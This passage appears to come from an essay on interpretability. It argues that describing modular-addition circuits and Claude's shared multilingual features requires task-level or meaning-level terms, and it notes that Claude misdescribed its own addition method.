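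Avoiding mental terms also makes it difficult to compare systems that work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers found different circuits for modular addition when they changed the training settings. Simpler one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, whereas transformers used far fewer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that received its numbers as pictures used the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's network. Claude adds 36 and 59 by another method, in which one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and a pocket calculator uses neither method.

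A description that lists only frequencies, features or voltages would leave out what these processes have in common, which is that they all add. Knowing that they add lets us predict, apart from errors, how each will answer a sum that nobody has tried. "Add" is not a mental term, but it describes the processes by the task they perform.

Comparisons between languages, by contrast, involve meaning. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and the model then answered in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The researchers could identify shared features by their numbers alone, since each feature has the same number in every language. But to explain why French and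 Chinese sentences with no words in common activate the same feature, they had to mention what the sentences mean.

Even here, some mental terms can be dropped without loss. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1. Anthropic comments that Claude "seems to be unaware" of the strategies it uses. The finding that Claude explained its own processing incorrectly can be stated without "unaware" but not without "incorrect", a word that has no equivalent in a description in numbers alone.
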